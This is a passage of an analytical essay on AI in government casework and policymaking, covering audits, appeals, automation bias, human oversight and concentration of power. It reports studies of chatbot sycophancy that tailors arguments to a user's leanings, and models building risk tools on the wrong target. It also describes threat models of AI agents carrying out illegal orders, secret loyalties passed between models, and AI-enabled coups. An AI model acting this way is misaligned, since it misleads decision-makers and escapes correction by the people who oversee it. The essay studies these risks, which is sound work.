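The union acknowledges that people processed the law change, so these mistakes are not evidence against automation. A supporter of automation could even argue that software would have dealt with the paperwork before anyone's payment stopped. The union replies that automating with less human oversight risks errors on a larger scale. This is a fair concern when a rule is badly designed, since Robodebt applied the same wrong calculation to hundreds of thousands of people. The mistakes are better evidence for the union's other complaint, that ministers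 gave a shrinking workforce a complicated law and too little time.

### Tools that help front-line staff

The British probation service's transcription tool, Justice Transcribe, looks like a counterexample, because it lets an officer focus on the person in front of her instead of taking notes. It saved 25,000 hours over five months, roughly the work of 33 full-time staff at 150 hours a month each.

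The Ministry of Justice developed the tool under its AI Action Plan for Justice, so this too is AI in casework on instructions from the centre. Unlike a fraud model, it automates a task that probation officers already had, summarising meetings, and the officer who was in the meeting can correct the summary from memory. Mistakes still matter, because a probation record can influence whether someone returns to prison.

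DWP's Whitemail tool has a similarly helpful purpose. It scans thousands of incoming letters for signs that the writer may be at risk of harm. The senior official whom Bowie calls David Black defends it by arguing that a false alarm does little harm and finding someone in crisis is very valuable. A fraud model with the same error rate can do far more damage, because the people it wrongly flags then have to prove their innocence.

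Good examples of casework tools that front-line staff started themselves are harder to find. Black says that "the best ideas tend to come from grassroots staff", but most of the successes he praises are official projects. The prime minister himself announced one of them, a tool that turns old planning documents into searchable data. Assist, which government communications staff built for their own profession, comes closer, but it isn't a casework tool. It comes with compulsory training, and people familiar with it consider it one of the civil service's best uses of AI.

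Grassroots tools may be more common than this suggests. A caseworker's private method for drafting letters leaves no public record, and once a ministry adopts a good idea, it becomes a ministry project. Civil servants also have limited influence over the official tools. Only 29% of those in the FDA union's survey said anyone had consulted them about AI at work. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, praises the department's experiments, including AI that helps keep child maintenance payments going, but finds that the department has more to do before staff feel confident trying new things.

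### How casework changes policy

The software that handles cases can also influence the people who make the rules. Antonio Cordella of the London School of Economics (LSE) and Francesco Gualdi of King's College London argue that AI helps governments deliver existing policies and can also change how they define a social problem, whom they consider deserving and how they justify their decisions. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* summarises their case study of SISFOH, the system Peru uses to assess household poverty and decide who can get social support.

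Cordella and Gualdi argue that poverty is complicated and a computer can only use the parts of it that officials have recorded. The system turns those records into categories that help determine who is eligible. They think this affects all three things that public administration has to balance: public benefit, political legitimacy and what government organisations can do.

A register might score households by the material of their walls, their cooking fuel and their electricity use. It would count a family with a dirt floor and a wood fire as poor, but not a shopkeeper in a brick house who lost her income last month. If the register lists 400,000 poor households, ministers budget for 400,000 and argue about what would help families like the first one. Policy then treats a sudden loss of income as if it weren't poverty, though nobody in government has decided that.

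Paper forms did this long before AI, and a simple points formula could do it just as well. The Dutch student-grant office had to standardise its forms before its computers could print letters. One case study can't establish how often it happens. Governments also have other sources of information about poverty, such as household surveys, which can reveal people the register misses. The effect should be strongest where ministers rely on the casework system to understand the problem as well as to sort claims.

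Casework is already changing a rule in Universal Credit. The claim reviews helped DWP identify claimants' failure to report changes in their lives as a major source of error, so the department is introducing a requirement for claimants to confirm their details periodically. Human reviewers found this pattern, but if a model chooses which claims they review, it will influence which patterns they can find.

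In a hypothetical set of 10,000 claims, 2,000 come from self-employed people. Errors affect 30% of the self-employed claims and 20% of the rest, or 600 and 1,600 claims, so self-employed people account for 27% of all errors. If a model rates their claims as riskier and fills 800 of 1,000 review places with them, then at the same error rates reviewers will find 240 errors among the self-employed and 40 among everyone else. A policy adviser who looks only at the reviews will see that 86% of the errors found come from self-employed people, and may well propose stricter rules for them.

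DWP can avoid this mistake because it also checks a random sample of claims every year for its fraud statistics. In the example, a large enough random sample would put the self-employed share of errors close to the true 27%. The adviser has to look at that sample too, even though the model's reviews will give her many more cases and much larger savings to show a minister.

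## What each order means for accountability

A benefits department can recheck a random sample of its decisions to find out how many were wrong, but nobody can do this with budgets. This is one reason to think that AI is easier to hold to account in casework than in policymaking, and that casework was the safer place for governments to start. Officials usually answer to an appeal body for a refused claim and to a parliament for a policy. Bovens calls the body they answer to a forum.

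### Reasons, appeals and audits in casework

A refused claim affects an identifiable person, who has a strong motive to find out whether the decision was right. The agency keeps a file on the case. In most democracies the agency must also give reasons, and the claimant can appeal to someone independent. Because the agency makes thousands of similar decisions, auditors can measure its error rate without waiting for anyone to complain.

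*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how unemployment benefit decisions are reviewed in Colorado. Claimants and their former employers can both appeal, which leads to a hearing before an administrative law judge. Separately, federal and state teams check a random sample of decisions every quarter for legal errors and poor reasoning.

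These protections are weaker in practice than they sound, partly because people can use them only if they know a decision was made. Someone whose claim is refused gets a letter, but someone a tool moves up a list of suspects may never hear about it. This problem is greatest in the middle of government, where software chooses whom officials will examine.

The reasons may also be useless to the person who receives them. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), Americans who had applied for food assistance said they struggled with the bureaucratic language of decision letters. They couldn't check how the agency had calculated their benefit and didn't understand their right to challenge the amount. One wanted to know whether a loan from a relative counted as income, because the answer seemed to depend on the caseworker. These problems arise without AI, but a tool that hides its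 calculation would add to them.

Appeals can be too slow to help. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that injured American veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a decision on a disability appeal in 2017, and that about 7% died waiting. They also cite a 44% error rate for food assistance refusals. Human casework can therefore be very inaccurate even with full appeal rights, and an AI tool should be judged against that record.

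AI might make appeals more common. The official Bowie calls David Black expects companies to help people claim every benefit they are entitled to, much as websites already help drivers dispute parking tickets. That would expose more wrong decisions, but it could also lengthen the queue.

Audits are the best of these protections, because they cover people who never complain. Suppose an agency makes mistakes in 1% of claims, and auditors check 1,000 claims at random. They should find about ten mistakes, and could be fairly confident that the true rate is between roughly 0.5% and 2%. But a group that makes up 2% of claimants would have only about 20 claims in the sample. Even if the agency got 10% of that group's claims wrong, the auditors would have a 12% chance of finding none of those mistakes. To protect small groups, auditors have to sample extra claims from them, which requires knowing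 who belongs to them. The British benefits department lacked that information for most of the characteristics that equality law protects.

### Missing safeguards in the American inventory

The US rules for high-impact AI require agencies to report on several of these protections, including testing and appeals. Brookings found that in the 2025 inventory, more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information.

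A blank field doesn't prove that the safeguard is missing. An agency may run an appeals process and fail to describe it, and agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place. But an outsider can't tell an incomplete form from a missing appeals process, so the inventory fails at its main purpose for the systems where it matters most.

The 32 uses that lost their stricter label between 2024 and 2025 were about 15% of the flagged uses that Brookings could match across the two years. Nine of them were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. An investigator who reads a case after software has ranked it still makes her own decision, so agencies may have been right that the AI was not the "principal basis" for it. But if the software ranks a real threat too low, she may not read that case, and no one will be able to appeal.

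Agencies do not always meet their legal duties when they use AI in casework, but those duties still make casework easier to hold to account, because a journalist, court or legislator can point to a specific one that an agency has failed to meet. No equivalent list of safeguards covers a chatbot that helps write a minister's briefing.

### Named ministers and private advice

The first argument for using AI in policy before casework is that there are few enough policy choices for outsiders to scrutinise each one. A department may decide a million claims a year, too many for anyone outside to follow closely, but make only a few dozen important policy choices. A minister is publicly responsible for each one. Members of parliament can question her about it, journalists can investigate it, and voters can remove the government.

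Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that outsiders need to understand both who is responsible for a government action and which reasons, evidence and assumptions went into it. In policymaking, it is clear who is responsible. If a minister cuts a benefit because of a bad AI summary, people know to blame the minister. The reasons are much harder to find out, because governments keep a lot of advice to ministers confidential so that officials will speak frankly.

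Parliamentary questions help only if the minister knows the answer. A minister who read a two-page note may not know that an adviser produced half of it with a chatbot, and the British government keeps no count of the written answers that involved AI. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government told Bowie that ministers have to be able to explain how and why a decision came about, and that generative AI makes this harder to guarantee because its output is difficult to trace or reproduce.

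Freedom-of-information law covers officials' chatbot records in principle. Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to recorded information that a public authority holds, whatever its format. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used the act to obtain Peter Kyle's ChatGPT conversations from his official role as technology secretary at the time. He had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. His department said he did not use the chatbot as a substitute for officials' advice.

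The conversations most relevant to policy are harder to obtain. The British act lets departments withhold information about how they formed a policy, unless the public interest in releasing it is at least as great as the public interest in withholding it. American law has a similar exemption for internal discussions that come before a decision. Conversations that nobody kept can't be released under either law. The British act can cover work messages on a private phone, but the department has to know they exist, which is a problem if Black is right that many civil servants use ChatGPT on their own phones.

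Even a complete record might not reveal what an AI summary left out. An investigator would need the original documents, the prompt, the model version, its answer and the official's edits, and would then have to read the documents herself. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) reports a small-scale check of this kind on a chatbot that answers questions about companies' privacy policies. In 12 of 368 answers, about 3%, the chatbot ignored or left out relevant information unless the user asked for it explicitly. The researchers could compare each answer with a single policy. A briefing on welfare reform may draw on hundreds of documents, and the 3% figure is no guide to how often its summary would omit something.

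A chatbot can also make a one-sided case from true statements. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of choice, the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person already leaned towards. An adviser who tells the chatbot which option the minister prefers may therefore get more reasons to choose it. A briefing that uses those reasons could mislead the minister even if every fact in it has been checked and is correct.

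One-sided advice doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. Giving to charity differs greatly from setting a budget, and people may have firmer views about their own money than a minister has about an unfamiliar regulation. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that advice has changed a decision because people found it convincing.

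### Ten thousand wrong decisions or one wrong assumption

In one hypothetical country, a million people receive a benefit, and a casework tool underpays 1% of them by £100 a week. In another, the casework is perfect, but the ministry set the benefit rate using a model that assumed people spend £5 a week less on heating than they do.

| | Mistakes in casework | Wrong assumption in the policy model |
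|---|---|---|
| People underpaid | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Loss for each person | £100 a week | £5 a week |
| Total loss | £1 million a week | £5 million a week |
| Does the payment match the law? | No | Yes |
| Can an individual appeal succeed? | Yes | No |

A claimant in the second country who appeals will lose, because the tribunal will find that the department paid her exactly what the law requires. Her only remedies are collective. She can campaign, vote or, in some countries, join a group that asks a court to strike down the rule. A court may do that if the government's reasoning was bad enough, but judges usually let ministers decide how generous a benefit should be. Most people would never notice the mistake, since £5 a week is a small amount and all their neighbours get the same rate.

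The 10,000 people in the first country are worse off individually but have better remedies. Still, if 1,000 of them appeal and 600 win, 9,400 remain underpaid. The right to appeal protects only those who use it, so the agency needs audits to find everyone else.

The contrast is less sharp in practice, because casework tools contain assumptions too, such as Robodebt's income averaging. When mistakes come from shared software, a single successful appeal could in theory lead to a correction for everyone. Caputo argues in AI's favour that correcting one biased official does little for other claimants, while a court order to fix an algorithm affects every case it handles. But the correction isn't automatic, since Robodebt's averaging continued after claimants had won at a tribunal.

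AI can now introduce such assumptions while it builds a tool. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) had recent language models build a system to predict risk in child welfare cases. A crucial choice in this kind of work is the target, meaning what the system should predict. Predicting whether officials will take a child into care, for instance, is different from predicting whether the child is in danger, because the first also depends on officials' habits. Each model tried 30 times without a hint about the target:

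| Model | Runs that acknowledged the issue in words | Runs that built the system on the right target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | 0 |

When the instructions gave more context, all five models built on the right target every time, so an official who knows what to specify can easily prevent the failure. The models also accurately described what they had built in nearly every run, so a careful reader could have caught the problem before anyone used the system. Once it was in use, a family could challenge a decision about their own child, but they probably wouldn't know that the score predicted the wrong thing.

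### How far people defer to machine advice

Both kinds of accountability rely on a person checking the AI's suggestions. If the caseworker or adviser accepts them without checking, her name on the decision means very little. Research on automation bias is therefore relevant to both, though nearly all the experiments on public officials concern casework.

Older experiments did not find that people defer to algorithms more than to human experts. In Dutch experiments published in 2023, participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, which conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The source made no significant difference in the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with 904. In the second, people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance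 when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes, regardless of the source. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither extra deference to algorithms nor this ethnic difference. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually careful.

Dutch police officers behaved more like the people in the second experiment. In *Just like I thought*, officers tested a realistic mock system for predicting crime, and they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. An officer like this will resist bad recommendations if her instincts are good, but biased instincts will lead her to resist good ones.

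In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline officials about the decision tools they used at work. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, fewer ignored it, and only rarely did any defer to it. Interviews are a weak way to detect deference, though, because an official who accepts the tool's answer without thinking may believe that she thought about it.

Unlike these older tools, language models give fluent answers on almost any subject, including subjects the user knows little about. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment using questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot. When the model gave no sources or explanation, participants agreed with 78% of its wrong answers and 67% of its right ones. The researchers attribute this difference to their choice of questions, for which the wrong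 answer sounded more plausible. The result shows how badly people can do on questions chosen to mislead them, and a caseworker's rarest and hardest cases may be a little like those questions.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles answered 45 difficult questions about California's food assistance rules. These caseworkers help people apply but do not decide claims. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers set in advance how many suggestions were right.

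| Suggestions | Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Low quality | 53–73% | 57% |
| Medium quality | 80–93% | 73% |
| High quality | 96–100% | 76% |

Good chatbot suggestions helped caseworkers a lot, but wrong ones cut their accuracy to 20%, from 38% among caseworkers who answered the same questions alone. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, by about two-thirds. Many caseworkers evidently gave up a right answer because the chatbot disagreed.

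They also rejected a lot of good advice. Anyone who had copied the high-quality chatbot would have scored at least 96%, so their own judgement lowered the results by about 20 points. The basic problem was that they couldn't tell good suggestions from bad. The correlation between the chatbot's accuracy and their estimates of it was 0.04, close to zero. They said they followed its suggestions about 70% of the time, and the quality of the suggestions made no significant difference to how often they agreed.

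The test used multiple-choice questions, and participants could not look anything up, while a real caseworker could open the rulebook. Over a third of the participants failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because real caseworkers are busy and distracted too, which seems reasonable.

The Colorado trial tested officials who do decide claims. Eight adjudicators wrote follow-up questions for the claimant or employer in 200 old unemployment claims where the person had quit a job. They had an AI tool that suggested topics and drafted questions in some weeks and worked without it in others, producing 788 drafts in all. Six senior staff and quality reviewers then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing which had involved AI.

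All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds a draft, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers had no clear preference for the drafts written with it. Every adjudicator said it was important to edit the AI's questions. This editing is roughly how oversight is supposed to work, but on complicated claims it used up the time the tool had saved.

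The tool helped two adjudicators who said it often gave them new topics to ask about. Without it, reviewers strongly preferred colleagues' drafts to those of these two adjudicators, but the gap disappeared when the tool was used. Two people are far too few to settle anything, but fairness between claimants depends on consistent quality across adjudicators. The agency's privacy rules also limited the researchers to a small open model, much weaker than those available in late 2026. A better model's drafts would probably need less editing, which would make it more tempting not to read them.

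The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The experiments on officials fit this conclusion well. They suggest that a person reviewing a machine's answer is an unreliable check when she lacks the time or knowledge to judge it herself, but they don't support a general claim that officials obey machines.

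### The dispute over human oversight

Many governments rely on an official to review an algorithm's output. Ben Green, who studies algorithms at the University of Michigan, reviewed 40 policies that require this kind of oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that they rest on an unexamined assumption that people can do the job, and that the evidence suggests they cannot. The published version, Green (2022), adds that such policies create a "false sense of security". An agency adopts a risky system because an official will review its output, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official.

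He proposes putting the burden on institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for that decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. It would then need the public or its representatives to review and approve this justification.

Snow's interviews and the Dutch police experiment weaken the bleakest reading of Green's argument, since officials in both often used their own judgement. But they don't justify the policies he criticises, because the police officers could as easily have overruled a correct recommendation, and the Los Angeles caseworkers did overrule many correct suggestions. Green also pointed out in 2025 that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*), so an experiment that gives people as long as they like may make oversight look better than it is in a busy office.

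Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson argue instead that AI doesn't make "ethics sinks" inevitable. They use the term for arrangements in which responsibility disappears because people treat the AI as if it could be responsible, and they attribute these arrangements to choices about how to design the technology and the institution. An AI can't take the blame, because punishment means nothing to a system whose memory and goals its operator can rewrite. People therefore have to remain responsible, and they must be able to verify that the system is working properly.

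They don't think this requires understanding how a model works internally. If a system highlights where two documents disagree, an official can check by reading them. Managers oversee human experts in a similar way, without following every step of their reasoning. This argument is convincing for a pair of short documents, but less so for a summary of 40,000 consultation replies, where checking the result properly means doing the work that the AI was meant to save.

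Green, Schmitz and Bryson disagree less than it first appears. All three warn against having officials take the blame for systems they couldn't control, and Green's demand for evidence is one way to meet Schmitz and Bryson's condition that people can verify the system. They differ on what to assume before the evidence arrives. Green would keep the system out until an agency has shown that oversight works, while Schmitz and Bryson are more confident that good design can make it work.

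The Colorado trial gives an idea of how much staff time it would take to produce Green's evidence. For several weeks, eight adjudicators and six reviewers had to spend part of their time on the trial instead of a backlog of real claims. The trial was worth the effort because it showed that the tool brought no average improvement, whereas users would have rated it excellent in a survey. But requiring democratic approval for each of the 445 high-impact uses in the American inventory would take a lot of legislators' time. Approval can also be an empty formality, as when the Dutch parliament passed the law behind SyRI without a debate.

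### AI as a way to inspect government

Caputo argues that AI could make agencies easier to inspect, contrary to the usual worry. Modern government needs experts, whose work is hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. American law has responded by requiring more procedure, which has itself become hard to follow. For example, the revision of one air pollution limit, finished in 2024, took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page explanation from the agency. Unlike earlier technologies, which produced more records for people to read, language models can help to read them.

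Caputo expects the largest gains in routine decisions about benefits and permits. Instead of a standard refusal letter, a claimant could get an explanation of which evidence was missing and what she would need for an appeal. That would help the food assistance applicants who couldn't understand their letters. The explanation would have to give the real reason for the refusal, but a language model can write a plausible reason whether or not that reason played any part in the decision. Caputo acknowledges this and adds that human officials can do the same.

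For technical rules, AI could show legislators which assumptions matter. Suppose a safety rule costs $800 million and should prevent 100 deaths. If the agency values each life saved at $10 million, the benefits are $1 billion, which exceeds the cost. At $7 million a life, the benefits are only $700 million, which doesn't. A legislator's assistant could ask an AI to find assumptions like this in a long document and show how changing them affects the result. On choices that depend mainly on values, such as privacy against security, Caputo thinks AI should only clarify the options, because letting it choose would make a political decision look neutral.

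He would attach new legal duties to these uses. An agency that relied on AI for a rule or a set of individual decisions would have to keep a file on the system, which courts could examine. The file would cover the system's purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses, later changes and the people responsible for it. If an update significantly changed the results, the agency would have to announce and explain the change. For example, if a new version of a model lowered the approval rate for 100,000 similar claims from 60% to 54%, 6,000 more claims would be refused although the law had stayed the same. Judges would give more weight to the decisions of agencies that had audited their systems properly.

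Much of this is an untested proposal, and Caputo describes several ways it could fail. An agency that controls the chatbot explaining its rule could make it play down the rule's costs. Suppliers may refuse to disclose how a system works. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of child welfare work, warns that restrictive contracts can prevent even the staff who use a model from getting information about it, and that these staff may come to rely on the model too much.

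The file would also suit casework better than policy advice. A fraud model is a distinct system with a launch date, an owner and a measurable error rate. An adviser may ask a general chatbot for ideas months before there is a formal proposal to attach a file to. A government could require advisers to save their prompts and answers, at little cost, so that a later inquiry could read them. But it would have to make advisers comply, and American agencies have so far not fully completed a much shorter form.

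## What each order means for the concentration of power

Appeals and audits happen after an agency has made a decision. Officials can sometimes stop a bad decision earlier by refusing to carry it out, and a government that replaces them with AI loses that check. This is the main reason to fear that automating casework would concentrate power. With AI in policymaking, the fear is instead that leaders might come to know far more than the parliaments and courts that are supposed to restrain them, or might rely on advice they can't judge from a few firms outside their control.

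### Why leaders need officials

The argument about casework has five premises, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Premise | Observed or forecast |
|---|---|
| Leaders need many people to carry out their orders | Observed |
| Some of those people refuse, delay or leak | Observed, but unreliable |
| AI will replace most of them | Mostly forecast |
| The AI will obey orders that people would resist | Forecast, and depends on the design |
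| Courts, parliaments and the press won't make up for the loss | Forecast |

A leader who signs an order still needs other people to carry it out. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, point out that a president's orders often have no real effect until public servants change what they do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also relied on many people. It employed 130,000 at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Somebody had to persuade those people that the work was acceptable, or at least pay them enough to do it.

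Officials also have reasons to resist. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, an article for the website Lawfare by the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), describes those that apply to American federal employees. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, and a later administration could prosecute those who obeyed an illegal order. Employees also have their own moral and political commitments. Some leak instead of refusing, and the article credits conscientious employees and officers with exposing the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

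Refusal by officials has even helped to defeat a coup. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops seized Berlin. Kapp occupied the ministries but couldn't run them, because many senior civil servants would not work for him, and the central bank would not give him money. A general strike, which probably did more to defeat him than the civil servants did, shut down much of the country, and Kapp gave up after four days.

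This check often fails. Australian officials kept Robodebt going for years after government lawyers advised that income averaging did not fit the law. Managers at the Dutch tax authority did not act when their own lawyer told them parents deserved compensation.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents to become able to do many civil servants' jobs. They see no reason the agents would, by default, have any of the incentives that lead people to resist. The government would also build its agents to keep secrets, so leaders might choose them for their most controversial work. Courts could be too slow to stop an agent, and the victim of a hack might not know the government was responsible if the agent didn't reveal whom it worked for.

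Software has already removed officials' chance to refuse in some narrow areas. No police officer has to agree to a Dutch speeding fine that starts with a camera, and nobody at Michigan's unemployment agency had to agree to about 40,000 of its fraud findings. But each of those systems did only one task. Agents that replace most of a department are still a forecast, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that AI has not yet transformed how the executive branch works.

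The agents also might not obey. Developers already train commercial models to decline some requests, including some from governments, but that protection lasts only as long as the developer maintains it. The Lawfare article's list of recent strains on American checks and balances begins with the government's attempts to make AI companies remove safeguards against government misuse.

### An order for 5,000 officials, or one change to a system

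Suppose a president secretly and illegally orders the benefits department to stop paying people who joined a protest. If people handle the claims, 5,000 caseworkers have to know about the order. If AI agents handle them, only the five people who can change the agents' instructions need to know.

Suppose also that each person who knows has a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling a journalist, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody leaks is then about 0.7% with 5,000 caseworkers (0.999^5,000) and 99.5% with five people.

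Refusing is a weaker check than leaking, because one leak can expose the order, while a refusal achieves little unless many people join in or the person refusing is hard to replace. If 20% of the caseworkers refuse, their managers can give the files to the other 4,000, who each get 25% more work, and the payments still stop, only a little later.

Real caseworkers also wouldn't decide independently of one another. The same threat could frighten all of them into silence, so having many of them protects the public less than this calculation suggests.

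Five people can be a strong check if the law gives some of them a veto. Suppose every change to the agents' instructions needs the approval of a department lawyer, an outside auditor and an official who reports to parliament, and each independently has an even chance of blocking an illegal change. All three would approve an illegal change only 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Automation reduces the number of people who can refuse, but a government can still decide how much power to give those who remain, and a leader who wants obedience has a reason not to give them a veto.

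Schneier and Sanders warn that a single prompt change could make an automated welfare programme systematically favour one group, and that one instruction could change whom immigration officers investigate. This is also a forecast. South Africa's pandemic grant is perhaps the closest real case, because new rules for the software helped to cut approvals by almost half in a month. But the government published those rules and campaigners could challenge them in court, whereas a hidden instruction to a language model would be harder to find.

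### Coups with fewer soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument about obedience furthest in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power illegally have always needed help from others, especially soldiers, and AI could make that help unnecessary. The report describes three dangers: AI systems openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with much more capable AI than everyone else.

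80,000 Hours explains how each might work. Military AI might be instructed to obey the head of state even when doing so breaks the law. A developer or a foreign spy might build a hidden loyalty into a model, and if that model helped to build the next one, it could pass the loyalty on. A group with far better AI than its rivals could use it to plan, persuade people or hack into military systems.

Nobody has yet carried out such a coup. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, though elsewhere a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power because the rest of the army stood aside. It also expects armies to be cautious about autonomous weapons, unless competition with a rival country makes them hurry.

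Most of this concerns armies and police forces, so it doesn't show that automating benefit claims makes a coup more likely. Automated civilian offices would matter more after a coup. Kapp couldn't get the ministries to work for him, but someone who seized control of an automated ministry could keep collecting taxes and paying pensions, which would give pensioners one less reason to join a strike.

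### Leaders who know more than parliament

AI in policymaking could strengthen leaders without replacing anyone who might disobey them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the executive branch to gain more from AI than Congress or the courts, partly because it has more tasks to use AI for. The executive branch can also act as one body, while members of Congress have to agree with each other first. National security secrecy may add to this advantage by hiding AI systems that would be hard to understand even if they were public.

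In November 2025, Britain's Cabinet Office and prime minister's office received Parlex, a small example of this kind of tool. It brings the views of members of parliament into policymaking and helps ministers prepare. A minister who knows early who will object to a bill, and why, can fix a real problem with it or make the smallest concession that will win the vote.

Parlex doesn't give the government much of a monopoly, because Parliament publishes its debates. The government has also released software that lets other people search those debates with a language model, so an opposition party could build something similar.

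The government's advantage is larger when it has data nobody else can see. Suppose a finance ministry uses AI to test 500 versions of a budget on every household's tax record, then picks the version that leaves the fewest voters in marginal seats more than £10 a week worse off. The opposition might have an equally good model but could run it only on published averages. It could criticise the budget but couldn't easily show how the ministry had chosen it.

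### Leaders who depend on the advice

AI could also leave leaders with less power than they appear to have. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments without a coup or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

The argument starts from the idea that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, work and military service. Historically, this dependence gave rulers a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Officials, soldiers and judges also use their own judgement when they apply the law. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, the state would need its citizens much less.

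Kulveit and colleagues identify several pressures that would push governments in this direction. A country that insisted on human decisions might fall behind its rivals. AI should eventually cost less than officials, and it wouldn't take bribes or build an independent power base. Each of these motives is reasonable, so a government could gradually reduce its citizens' influence without ever deciding to.

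Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Officials might need more AI to check the answers. Meanwhile, public services could improve and crime could fall, so people might not notice what they had lost. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could, in the worst case, lead to human extinction.

The best evidence for their starting point comes from states that live on oil money. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, which makes them less responsive to everyone else. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. That suggests a country with strong institutions before the money arrives has a better chance of keeping them. However, oil money can replace only taxpayers, while AI could also replace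 officials and soldiers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and similar ones for assuming that technological progress would continue without interruption. The objection is fair for the extreme versions, because advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and steady investment, which a society in serious trouble might not be able to maintain. It is weaker against a milder version in which the economy does well and only citizens' influence declines.

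Observed use falls far short of this. No documented case clearly shows that AI changed a minister's decision, but governments keep too few records for that to be very reassuring.

### The firms behind the tools

Dependence on suppliers is much easier to observe. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained that Britain's public sector depends on a few large technology providers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and AWS, and that the government seems "worryingly comfortable" with this. Nearly every British public body relies on computing rented from the big American cloud companies, according to *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026).

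A supplier in this position can raise prices once switching has become expensive, withdraw the product, or change the model so that its answers favour certain policies. Schneier and Sanders warn that outsiders would be unable to see such changes, and that political leaders could pressure the firms to make them. Control could therefore run in either direction between the firm and the government.

The supplier's own government also has power, because it can restrict access to the models. In June 2026 a US government order suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026). Limits on OpenAI's newest models followed. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that in July British MPs pointed to both restrictions when they warned that friendly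 countries might not always supply Britain with important technology.

Using several suppliers protects a government against problems with one firm, but not against decisions by the country where all the firms are based. If a government spreads ten tools among three American firms and one firm fails or raises its prices, at least some of the tools keep working on the old terms. But all ten could stop if Washington restricts exports.

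A government could build its own model, but that would be expensive. According to a UK Parliament transcript, the minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that Britain was not trying to spend a huge amount of public money on one of the most capable large language models. A cheaper option is to download a model and run it on government computers, where the developer can't switch it off. However, the downloaded model that Colorado's unemployment agency tested was much weaker than the best commercial models.

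Dependence may also make a government a weaker regulator. The British government gives civil servants a package of AI tools called Humphrey. A critic quoted in *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance* argued that Britain can't regulate AI firms effectively while building their products into its own work so quickly. The conflict of interest is real, but a large customer also has bargaining power, and a department that uses a model every day may understand its faults better than one that doesn't.

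Suppliers' importance and an export restriction are documented, but the secret tilting of a government's policy advice by a firm is so far a forecast. If a firm did this carefully, a department would find it very hard to notice, because staff would have to tell a deliberate tilt from an ordinary mistake.

### Why obedience might be a good thing

The case for letting officials refuse orders can overstate how brave and fair officials are. One Dutch official turned down a student because the student had arrived by car. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences after the US Supreme Court had ruled that same-sex couples could marry. A judge jailed her for several days, and her deputies issued the licences. People who want officials to be able to resist bad orders also have to accept some resistance to good ones, or find a way to separate the two.

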